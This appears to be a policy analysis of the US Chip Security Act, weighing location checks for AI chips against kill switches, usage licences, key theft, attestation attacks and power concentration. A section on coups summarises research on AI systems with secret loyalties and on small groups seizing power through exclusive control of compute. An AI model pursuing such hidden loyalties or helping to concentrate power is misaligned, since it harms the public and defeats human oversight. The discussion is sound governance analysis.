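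A stop order against smuggled chips could be issued slowly, because the chips may already have been missing for months. The key holder could therefore keep the signing key in a vault and require three officials to assemble it. That wouldn't work for daily usage licences, because a million chips would need about 12 new signatures every second. A government that wanted to shut chips down in an emergency couldn't keep the key in a vault either, because it would need to act quickly.

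The best-known recent attack on a means of government access was on American telephone networks. A 1994 law requires phone companies to build in the means for court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders, which could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching.

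The case is weaker evidence than people often claim. Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the hackers mainly wanted broad access to Americans' information, and the FBI and CISA did not say that the hackers got in through the interception systems. The intrusion shows that attackers will take surveillance records once they are inside, but not that they broke in to get them.

In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches to listen to about a hundred phones, including the Greek prime minister's. The manufacturer had built these functions into the switches, so the intruders didn't have to build their own.

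The location system's list of chips that had failed a check would be its equivalent of the FBI's wiretap list. A smuggler who could read it would know which chips BIS had noticed and which front companies to abandon. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. This would make it harder for chips to go missing unnoticed as they pass between companies, but it would put all the records in one place. Deleting old records and keeping investigations in a separate system would reduce the damage from a leak.

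### The Center's criticism and the supporters' answer

In its criticism of the bill's original texts, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries about two kinds of attack. Manufacturers sell the same chips to the US government, its armed forces and its allies, so someone who found a flaw in the location mechanism might be able to locate chips at sensitive American sites. An attacker might also get in through the mechanism and disable the chips. The Center adds that old chips could keep these flaws after the rules had changed, leaving security teams with more outdated equipment to protect.

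The Center goes too far when it says that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. It bases this on the original bill's order to study further mechanisms, but a study doesn't require manufacturers to install them. The concern that built-in controls could give intruders a way in doesn't depend on that study. Programmers make mistakes, and a flaw in software with access to a machine can let an intruder do things the software was never meant to do.

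Tech Policy Press carried a similar warning that any tracking system would immediately become a vulnerability. Some of its examples, such as GPS parts and location beacons, don't apply to a timing check, which uses neither.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that location software would add very little to the monitoring and attestation that data-centre GPUs already support.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports the fund's argument on this point. For a customer who already runs the software, a rough location would be a small addition to the data it sends out. Nvidia says the software can only read data, not change how a GPU operates.

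The fund's answer works less well for operators who have never installed such software, because they would have to add a new program and a new outside connection. It also focuses on how much data the software sends, but the danger depends more on what an intruder could do through the software. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring tool made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates. Orion had no kill switch either, but it gave the hackers a way into government departments and large companies.

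### The keys manufacturers already hold

Chip owners already depend on the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware. Anyone who stole it could sign firmware that spies on the chip's work or stops the chip from starting.

But firmware signing mainly protects owners. Without it, anyone who got into a server for a few minutes could replace the GPU's firmware. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) makes a similar point about the Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. CNAS contrasts the module with Clipper to show that built-in controls can be good or bad for the user.

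Signing keys do get stolen, even from rich technology companies. In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which criminals soon used to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. The certificates were for Windows programs, not GPU firmware.

A remote shutdown command would add a security risk even if, as its defenders could argue, a stolen firmware key could already do as much harm. The thief would have to get the malicious update onto each machine, and a careful operator tries an update on a few machines before installing it on thousands. A stop command is designed to avoid that delay, and would reach every connected chip at once without anyone having to install anything.

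A separate stop key would also give thieves a second target. If, for illustration, each key had a 1-in-200 chance of being stolen in any year, the chance of a single key being stolen over ten years would be about 5 percent, and the chance of at least one of two being stolen would be nearly 10 percent. The manufacturer could use its firmware key for both jobs, but then it would have to use its most valuable key every time it stopped a chip.

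A location check doesn't add a new key that can be used to control the chip. It could still make updates riskier if the law required operators to install them quickly, because operators would have less time to notice a bad one. Regulators could avoid most of this risk by giving operators a few weeks to install each update.

### What broken attestation means

Location checks depend on attestation, and researchers have repeatedly broken attestation on other companies' processors. In October 2025, the TEE.fail project extracted secret attestation keys from Intel server processors. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed how to forge the evidence an Intel processor gives that a protected program is trustworthy. Two months later, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported an attack that forged such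 evidence on AMD processors.

None of these attacks extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU, but they are a good reason to doubt confident claims that it can't be done. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, written partly by a company that sells location checks, describes the private key in an advanced chip as "unextractable", which is also what Intel intended its keys to be.

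The DDRop attack needs physical access to the server. Guards at a reputable cloud provider may keep attackers away from the servers a company rents, but a regulator checking on a smuggler has no such protection, because the smuggler owns the servers and can work on them for as long as necessary.

Cheating would still take a lot of work, because a location check verifies each chip individually and a smuggler would need a separate key for every missing chip. The plot that prosecutors described in March 2026 probably involved about 4,800 chips in servers worth $170 million. If each key cost $5,000 to extract, hiding all the chips would have cost the smugglers $24 million, or 14 percent of the servers' value. That would deter some smugglers but not others, so a check that experts can break may still be worth having.

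Attestation can also mislead people without anyone breaking a chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that lets a customer confirm that a server is running genuine, unaltered software. The researchers found that an attacker could show the customer a genuine server while sending the connection to a different machine. None of the seven ways they tested of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this.

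A timing check handles that trick better, because the detour makes the chip look farther away. An auditor who accepts a signed report without timing the reply lacks this protection. Nvidia's May 2026 description of Fleet Intelligence explains how the tool confirms that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, but not how it would prove where the GPU is. BIS should ask about this before relying on the tool for audits.

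These failures mostly make location checks less reliable, not more dangerous to honest owners. A forged report deceives the regulator but doesn't let anyone command a chip. But if designers make chips stop automatically whenever a check fails, as in region locking, an attacker could shut down an honest owner's data centre by blocking its messages to the landmark servers, without stealing any key.

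### What a fair test would look like

The evidence is strongly against secret access and commands that stop a chip. Engineers can make a stop command safer by splitting its key and delaying its orders, but the command still lets an outsider switch off somebody else's machine, so anyone who steals the key can do the same. Usage licences carry a smaller version of this risk, which grows as the licences get shorter.

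There is much less evidence against location reporting. The main uncertainty is whether an attacker could use the software to get further into a machine, and neither the Center nor the supporters have offered a test that would resolve this.

Abelson and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing government access first publish concrete technical requirements, so that industry, academics and the public can look for weaknesses and hidden costs. The same rule would suit location checks. Nvidia or the Commerce Department could publish the full design and code, then pay an independent laboratory, chosen by neither of them, to attack two identical groups of GPUs. One group would run Nvidia's normal firmware and monitoring software, and the other would run the same software with the location check added.

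The Center would have its proof if the attackers found a way to read data, change settings or stop chips only in the group with the location check, since a flaw found in both groups would not be caused by the check. A separate team with physical access to the chips could try to extract their keys and report how much each extraction cost. The laboratory should also give some testers an ordinary employee's access to the landmark servers, since an insider wouldn't need to break in.

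CSET already recommends a testing period in which companies try different methods before BIS requires any of them, and the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would give Commerce 210 days to report on which mechanisms work, so a laboratory would have time to look for flaws. It could still miss some, so the manufacturer should keep paying rewards for new flaws after the checks begin. Operators of the most sensitive sites might still prefer in-person inspections, which the bill allows and which add no code to the chip.

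## Whether location checks would lead to remote control

A critic can accept that a location check gives nobody power over a chip and still oppose it, expecting it to lead to something that does. The argument is that once the government has a system for checking where chips are, it will find some in the wrong place, and officials will come under pressure to act. Switching the chips off would be the easiest response, so officials would ask for a way to do it. Laboratory tests of a location check cannot settle whether this will happen, because they show what the check does today and not what officials will ask for in five years.

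The possibility of a remote shutdown rule counts against location checks only if the checks make such a rule more likely. It isn't enough that the same people want both, because they might pursue shutdown anyway.

### The first three steps

The first step has largely happened. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website, reported in July that the Chip Security Act would go into the Senate's defence bill, and by early December congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include it. Nvidia has separately announced that foreign neoclouds must run Fleet Intelligence. But people might end up doing most of the checking. The Act's June 2026 text accepts audits and company certifications, and an inspector who counts servers installs nothing that could later transmit a shutdown order.

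The second step is close to certain if the checks cover many chips. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once chips are overseas. Location checks would separate the chips that smugglers very probably hadn't taken from those worth investigating, and there would be some in the second group.

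There is also good evidence that smuggling cases put pressure on Congress. The Super Micro indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency in March 2026, and on 3 December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described another case renewing that pressure. The three measures that lawmakers tried to attach to the defence bill in response would check where chips are, restrict sales of the best ones, and restrict sales of chip-making machinery. None would disable a chip that somebody already has. So far, pressure has mostly pushed Congress towards restricting sales.

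### Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting

Supporters of the argument can cite Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. On 5 May 2025, ten days before the House bill appeared, he told Reuters that he planned a bill that would direct US regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for keeping them from booting if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. Commerce would have had six months to write the regulations.

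The second part would have been a usage licence as defined here, enforced at start-up. Reuters reported that it was technically harder than location verification. Foster thought it was time to start discussing both in detail with chip makers, and said the question for them was "How would you actually implement this?"

Neither the bill that Huizenga introduced with Foster's support nor the Senate bill of the previous week included the start-up rule. Reuters had found support in both parties for Foster's effort. But the two leaders of the House's China committee it quoted, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, spoke only about location. Foster is still pursuing the idea and now plans a separate bill to require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

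Foster, an influential supporter of location checks, also wants a much stronger control. But he wanted the start-up rule before any location requirement existed, so his position doesn't show that one leads to the other. The checks could still help him argue for the rule. He now relies on smuggling estimates that even specialists distrust. After a few years of checks, he could give his colleagues a count of missing chips, with serial numbers, though a small count could weaken his case.

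### What the bill lets Commerce add later

The bills' original texts contained a more direct route to shutdown. The Senate's bill of May 2025 gave the Secretary of Commerce a year to assess further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. If the Secretary found any mechanism appropriate, the bill said the Secretary "shall" require it within another two years. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the House bill, has the same provisions. A Secretary who found a kill switch appropriate could therefore have made it compulsory within three years without another vote in Congress.

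The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law criticised these texts and warned that policymakers might well require kill switches. It pointed to proposals from RAND and CNAS in January 2024, including RAND's for "fixed-set" chips, which could communicate only with certain other chips. A stolen fixed-set chip would still work, but the thief couldn't easily combine thousands of them to train a large model. The bill gave Commerce a way to impose a kill switch but did not itself require one.

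Later drafts closed much of that route:

| | May 2025 bills | August 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study of ways to change how smuggled chips function** | Required | Removed | Removed |
| **Study of ways to check what chips are computing** | Required | Removed | Removed |
| **Study of any other method against unauthorised use** | Required | Required | Required |
| **Study may serve any national security or foreign policy goal** | Yes | Yes | No |
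| **Deadline for the first study** | One year | Two years | Two years |
| **If Commerce finds a suitable mechanism** | It must require it | It must require it | It may require it |
| **Clause on kill switches** | No | Yes | Yes |

The change from "must" to "may" came after the August 2025 draft. Rehman, who wants faster and stricter checks, noticed it in the committee's March 2026 text and listed it among the ways the bill had become weaker, but it is an improvement for anyone worried about remote control.

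Under the June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess "what enhancements, if any" would improve the mechanisms already in use, and would repeat the assessment annually for three more years. Each time, Commerce would have to estimate the effect on chips' performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and the cost of defeating the method at scale. It would then have to report to Congress on any mechanisms it plans to require, in an unclassified document that may have a classified annex.

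If the Secretary finds an enhancement appropriate, the Secretary may require it within two years of completing the assessment. For a law enacted at the end of December 2026, the first assessment would be due in December 2028 and the last in December 2031. The text is unclear on whether each yearly assessment opens a new two-year period. If it does, Commerce could add requirements as late as December 2033. The Secretary could also act before these deadlines.

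Any new requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An operator in Johor that installed its chips in 2028 would not have to add a mechanism that Commerce first required in 2030, unless those chips were later re-exported or transferred. The Secretary must also prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks.

The bill's text leaves the Secretary some room to require a kill switch. The assessment must still cover "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" for preventing unauthorised use, which would include a shutdown feature, and one of the listed purposes, better compliance with export law, is broad. But an enhancement is supposed to improve mechanisms that verify whether a chip has been diverted, which switching it off does not do. The kill-switch clause is a further obstacle. A Secretary determined to require shutdown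 would probably do better to rely on the general export-control powers, which exist whether or not the bill passes.

So the bill's provisions for later mechanisms were a serious reason to object to the May 2025 texts, but they are a fairly weak reason to object to the June 2026 text. The negotiators could still change its wording.

### Is switching a chip off the cheapest response?

The fourth step probably fails for smuggled chips. Most of them will fail a timing check by not responding, and a chip that is cut off from the landmark servers cannot receive a stop order either.

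Only an expiring licence or a location lock would stop such a chip, and the manufacturer would have to spend years developing a robust version of either and build it into the chip before selling it. BIS can already refuse the distributor's next order, at almost no cost, or refer the case to prosecutors.

Location checks would still make a lock cheaper to add later, because they would put in place most of what a licence provider needs. Commerce would have a register of chips and a staff to run it, manufacturers would have a tested way to identify each chip, and operators would be used to installing software because a government requires it. The missing part would be the circuitry that enforces a licence on the chip, which is the most expensive part.

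Location checks are most likely to lead to remote control if they reveal missing chips but BIS can do little about them. Suppose the checks showed 5,000 chips disappearing every month, and the companies that bought them had dissolved before BIS could contact them. Lawmakers would then know how badly their controls were failing, and Foster would have a proposal for a lock ready. The case for a lock would be weaker if the checks deterred most smuggling or BIS caught the intermediaries.

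### Four cases of existing dependence

People who expect location checks to lead to remote control regularly cite four cases in which a supplier switched something off or was thought able to. Some of these cases are much better documented than others, and in all four the supplier's power came from a dependence that already existed.

The closest parallel to the argument about chips is the farm machinery that Russian troops took from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol in 2022, because it was both tracked and locked remotely. CNN reported that the troops took 27 machines and that GPS showed some of them more than 700 miles away, in the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt. Its main source was a local businessman whom it didn't name for his safety. People usually credit the dealer with locking the machines, but the report doesn't establish whether the dealer or the manufacturer sent the command. It mentions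 no government order, so the authority for the lock seems to have come only from ownership of the stolen machines. The machines already had the remote lock before the theft, so it wasn't added as a result of tracking them.

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the extreme-ultraviolet machines it had sold to TSMC in Taiwan, and that it had reassured Dutch officials of this when they discussed a possible Chinese invasion. The sources were anonymous and ASML declined to comment. Nobody has switched the machines off. Bloomberg didn't describe a law that would require ASML to act, so it is unclear who would give the order. Even without a remote command, the machines would soon stop working if ASML stopped maintaining them. The US government has already used that kind of dependence against China. After its October 2022 rules restricted Americans from supporting advanced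 Chinese chip plants, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the memory-chip maker YMTC.

The dispute over Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), has the clearest legal basis. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned him by executive order, which barred American companies from providing him with services. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". Both sides agree that he lost the account but disagree over how far Microsoft was responsible. Disconnecting him required no new feature, because any email provider can close an account.

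Evidence for a kill switch in the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, is the thinnest of the four. The rumour spread in March 2025 after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody has published evidence to the contrary. But the jets need American spare parts, software updates and data files about enemy radars and missiles, so even without a kill switch, the United States could make a foreign fleet much less useful over some months by withholding them.

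These cases are poor evidence that monitoring creates remote control, but much better evidence that a government or supplier will use such control once it has it, sometimes for purposes the customer never considered. When the ICC bought office software, it presumably didn't expect access to depend on an American president's foreign policy. Chip customers already depend in a similar way on Nvidia's firmware and support, and still would if Congress dropped location checks.

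### Two cases where somebody added a lock

Anti-theft features on phones are a better precedent for the critics' argument, though critics seldom cite them. Apple introduced Find My iPhone in 2009, which let owners locate a lost phone or erase it. Thieves kept stealing phones because they could turn the feature off or wipe the phone and sell it. In 2013 New York's attorney general and San Francisco's district attorney began campaigning publicly for a kill switch. That September Apple added Activation Lock, which stops anyone from reactivating an erased iPhone without the owner's password. In August 2014 California passed a law requiring a similar feature on new smartphones made from July 2015.

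Phones went through nearly the whole chain. First came a tool for locating them, then continued theft and public pressure, and about five years after the first tool, a law made a lock compulsory. The lock also resembles Foster's start-up rule, since a phone that lacks permission won't work even if the thief keeps it offline.

The important difference is that the phone's owner controls the lock, which is why Reber rejected the comparison between phones and GPUs. California's lawmakers were giving people more power over their own property, which is easy to vote for. A start-up licence for AI chips would give that power to someone else, and the buyers, the manufacturer and several foreign governments would all have reasons to fight it. The phone case shows that lawmakers may go beyond tracking when tracking fails, but that step would probably be harder to pass for AI chips than it was for phones.

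Machine tools are a closer legal parallel to chips, but a weaker one for the order in which controls developed. Japanese manufacturers such as DMG Mori fit some of their precision machines with relocation detectors. If someone moves the machine, it locks, and the buyer has to ask the manufacturer to unlock it. The manufacturers' manuals and product information describe this feature. They include it to help meet export-control obligations, because the same machine can make parts for cars or for uranium centrifuges.

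Here export controls did lead to a lock that outsiders control, on equipment that honest customers had paid for. But the manufacturers introduced the lock without first introducing a location-reporting system. That supports the fear that governments and manufacturers will accept disabling features for the sake of export controls, and undermines the idea that refusing location checks would prevent such features.

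### How much the checks add to the risk

I think a location requirement would make a later disabling requirement somewhat more likely, mainly by providing a count of missing chips and an administrative system for dealing with them. The increase would probably be modest, because chips would still lack the hardware needed to disable them and buyers would still object. It would be larger under a law like the original Senate bill, which required Commerce to study the next step and then take it. If Congress rejected location checks and smuggling continued, demand for a start-up lock might also grow, so rejecting the checks wouldn't reliably prevent one.

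Congress could reduce the risk by forbidding the Secretary to require, under this Act or any other existing export power, any feature that lets an outsider stop or slow an exported chip. This would be much stronger than the kill-switch clause, which says only what the Act doesn't direct the Secretary to do. It wouldn't affect location checks, since they don't need such a feature. Supporters who say they don't want kill switches should find it easy to accept, though Foster might not.

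Commerce could also write a rule that keeps location checks technically separate from remote control. The location software should be able to read a chip's identity and sign a reply, but not change the chip's settings, and outside engineers should be able to verify this after each update. The rule should list the consequences of a failed check, starting with a query to the operator and ending with a refusal of further exports. If officials later wanted to add shutdown to that list, they would have to propose it openly and get manufacturers to build it.

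A later Congress could repeal any such ban, however it was drafted. But lawmakers would have to vote on remote shutdown itself, knowing its costs and risks, instead of leaving the decision to a Secretary's 2030 finding about "enhancements".

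## Whether on-chip controls would concentrate power over computing

Anyone voting on remote shutdown would also have to decide who could order it. A few companies and governments already have great power over AI chips, so a new control would concentrate that power further only if it let someone do something they can't do today. Location checks add little new power, but usage licences and stop commands could add a lot, depending on how many people have to agree before a chip stops.

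### Who controls AI computing now

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales and ownership. The group converts each chip to H100 equivalents based on its top speed, which is only a rough guide to its usefulness, and its data miss some owners. Even if the 71 percent figure is off by a few points, the five companies owned most of the compute.

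Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's fame suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about 25 percent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from TPUs, the chips it designs itself. TPUs are therefore about 19 percent of the total, so Nvidia's share can't be much above 80 percent, and it is probably between 60 and 75 because AMD, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips. Nvidia also depends on a few large buyers. Its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, by Epoch AI's reading of the company's disclosures.

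Manufacturing is more concentrated, because TSMC makes the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated that TSMC earned about 70 percent of contract chip-making revenue in the second quarter of 2025, in a market that includes older, simpler chips that many other factories can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

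Some of the best-known AI developers own few chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both rent nearly all of them from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A large cloud company could therefore already harm a leading developer seriously by ending a contract.

### Four possible key holders

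The table assumes that chips need a renewable licence and compares who might sign it.

| Key holder | What it could see | What it could permit or stop | How much of this is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A government** | Which chips seek renewal and how much they have computed | Any chip that obeys its key, at home or abroad | Most of it. It can already block sales and seize equipment on its own territory, but it can't stop foreign machines from a distance |
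| **A chipmaker** | The same, for chips it designed | Any chip of its own design, including those its competitors bought | Much of it. It can already withhold updates and support, which usually takes months to hurt |
| **A cloud operator** | How its customers use its chips | Its customers' access to those chips | Almost nothing, unless the key also covered machines it doesn't own |
| **A group of governments** | Whatever its members agree to share | Any chip, once enough members sign or refuse to sign | All of it, since no such group exists |

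A cloud operator would gain least from holding the key, because it can already suspend a customer's account. If someone else held the key, the big cloud companies would lose power, since their machines would need an outsider's signature to run. Their customers would be no freer. Anthropic, for example, would still depend on its cloud companies and would also depend on the key holder.

A chipmaker might refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to security. O'Gara and colleagues point out that on-chip checks could help a company like Nvidia enforce its terms of service and keep cheaper gaming chips out of data centres. They present this as a reason for companies to adopt the checks, but a chipmaker could also use them against customers that compete with it. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips while designing rivals to them, and a chipmaker that controlled licences could offer such customers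 shorter ones or charge for each renewal. Competition law would forbid some of this, but cases take years. At present, a buyer in a dispute with Nvidia can keep using the chips it already has.

A government would gain most, partly because it could order a chipmaker under its laws to use the company's key.

It also matters which chips have the control. If only Nvidia's did, Google could keep using its TPUs while competitors waited for licence renewals. Google already held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so requiring licences only for Nvidia's chips could strengthen the largest owner. A fair system would have to cover every major designer, but whoever held its keys would then have power over nearly all new AI chips.

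### How a key could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove an old protection against coups. People who seize power have needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a few leaders might be able to seize power without those people. The report describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to a particular leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

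Someone who held the key to a chip shutdown system could gain exclusive access to computing by shutting down everyone else's chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had 10 percent of that. If the key holder shut down the other four developers' chips, even SpaceXAI would have no rival of its size. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, so the key holder would also have to shut down many other data centres, which the same key could do.

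A government can already stop a data centre by sending police to cut the power. But that takes officers, technicians and someone at the electricity company at every site, and each of them can object, delay or call a journalist. Refusing to sign the licence that the chips need to run might take one official. Control of the signing key is dangerous in the way Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because it reduces the number of people who have to cooperate.

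For this scenario to happen, Congress would have to require licences for chips inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act doesn't do, and manufacturers would have to build chips that enforce them, which don't exist now. Older chips would keep running without licences. A plotter could use a location register to find rivals' chips, but would still have to send people to the sites.

Without any conspiracy, a president could order a foreign competitor's chips shut down during a trade dispute, perhaps lawfully. That seems much more likely than a coup, and is reason enough not to give one government the key that controls the chips.

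The same technology might also protect against a coup. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely automated army effectively controls the country. They suggest that guarantees built into its chips could help keep the army under civilian command. For example, the chips might accept new instructions only if several separate offices had signed them, though the protection would depend on which offices were chosen.

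### What the controls might replace

Export bans also concentrate power over computing. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable checks could make regulators less likely to extend these bans to more countries. With such checks, a buyer in Thailand could well end up with more computing and more independence than under a ban.

But part of the example depends on more than a location check. In it, the US government finds smuggled chips and deactivates them, so that companies can keep selling to the countries the chips passed through. Honest buyers would then own chips that Washington could switch off. They might still accept this, since such a chip is more useful than no chip, but the US government would have given up some power over sales in return for a new power over machines already sold. A location check alone would be better for buyers, if Washington thought it was enough.

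Supporters also hope that verifiable limits could restrain the most powerful countries and companies. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying. Chips that could report the size of a training run without revealing how it worked would make such an agreement easier to trust, and the agreement would also bind the largest companies.

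Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of a race between two equal blocs to see whether such an agreement would last. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, while losing the race, or suffering a catastrophe that harms both, is worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Both blocs do better by keeping the agreement as long as

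*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, so the agreement holds if *q* is below about 74 percent. Quick detection keeps *q* low, because the other bloc can respond before it falls far behind.

The result depends heavily on *W*, the value a government places on winning. A government with a *W* of 3 would break the agreement unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was above one third, even if moving first gave it no advantage (*q* = 50 percent). Leaders who badly want to dominate others have a high *W*, so verification alone is least likely to stop the people who most need restraining. Rules enforced by the chips could slow them down, but someone would have to hold the keys.

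### How flexHEG would work

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most developed proposal for enforcing rules without giving one party control. Aarne, Petrie and others set it out in three linked papers commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the manufacturer seal an AI chip, its memory and a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If sensors detected a break-in, the device would wipe its secret keys and might also permanently disable the AI chip. The mechanism that does this would be separate from the rest of the device, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

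Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the second processor, called the guarantee processor. It signs a record of the chip's work, and many such processors can combine their records into a single statement. Suppose three clusters contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to training a model. Their guarantee processors could together certify that the training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold, without disclosing the exact total or anything about the model's design.

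The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by halting a training run that exceeds an agreed size. The manufacturer stores the public keys of whoever may change those rules, which could be the chip's owner, one government or several. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the processor would then block the AI chip until the owner installed an approved update. Expiring rules make flexHEG a form of usage licensing.

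An owner could also use flexHEG only to prove things to others, without letting anyone else impose rules through it. Petrie and colleagues say this version would give governments no coercive power they don't already have. That is true of the device itself, but a government could still punish an owner who declined to provide the proof.

The papers don't give a firm price. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess how much extra cost would count as a serious burden: 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances ($3 million to $6 million for a $300 million data centre), 5 percent if regulations required the device ($15 million), and 20 percent if it had high-level political support ($60 million).

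They also estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the device to all leading chips. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for the most advanced AI development. Work that began in December 2026 would therefore become effective between 2030 and 2034. Fitting a separate device to existing chips would be quicker, but owners could detach it more easily. Large-scale use by 2027, the hope expressed in the papers, now looks out of reach for the built-in version.

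One unsolved problem is that a guarantee processor can count operations but can't determine whether someone searching for flaws in software means to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues gave up, at least for early versions, on the original idea of a device that would enforce every rule by itself and never report to anyone. That idea relied on permanent limits on future rules, such as a ban on ever adding a kill switch, and nobody knows how to define "kill switch" precisely enough for a processor to detect one.

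Trust in the factory is another problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have about a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls below 10 percent. These inspections might be enough to stop a secret training project, which needs thousands of chips, but one compromised device could be enough to steal a finished model.

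Two rival blocs could instead each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. This would protect the rules better than it protects the owner, because neither bloc could secretly loosen the rules, but either could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of shared keys

Several governments can share control of a licence if each holds its own signing key. The chip stores the public keys of all *n* holders and accepts a renewal only if at least *k* of them have signed it. Holders can stop the chip by refusing to sign, but it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to leave fewer than *k* willing signers. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If three of five holders must sign, two refusals still leave three who can.

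With a stop command, by contrast, the chip keeps running until *k* holders sign an order, so requiring more signatures makes a shutdown harder.

| Signatures required, out of five | Refusals that would idle a chip needing renewal | Signatures that would stop a chip by command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 5 | Any 1 |
| 2 | Any 4 | Any 2 |
| 3 | Any 3 | Any 3 |
| 4 | Any 2 | Any 4 |
| 5 | Any 1 | All 5 |

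A treaty requiring five governments to approve any stop command would be cautious, because no government could shut the chips down alone. If all five instead had to approve each licence renewal, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing. Anyone judging a shared-key proposal therefore needs to know whether its signatures authorise shutdowns or renewals.

Requiring every signature also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each of five holders had a 1 percent chance in any month of failing to sign because of a computer fault or a domestic political crisis, and these failures were unrelated. The chips would stop in about 5 percent of months if all five had to sign, about once in a thousand months if four had to, and about once in 100,000 months if three had to.

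Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This protects owners very well, but it also lets any one state keep a smuggler's chips running. If China were one of those states, the licence would be useless for enforcing American export controls against it. Shared keys therefore suit an agreement about how everyone may use AI far better than a rule that some signatories want to impose on another.

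Governments also don't act independently. If the United States and two close allies held three of five keys, and renewals needed three signatures, the three could idle anyone's chips by acting together. In a crisis, they might act as a single key holder. The protection against misuse therefore depends on how many rivals, not how many governments, would have to agree to a shutdown.

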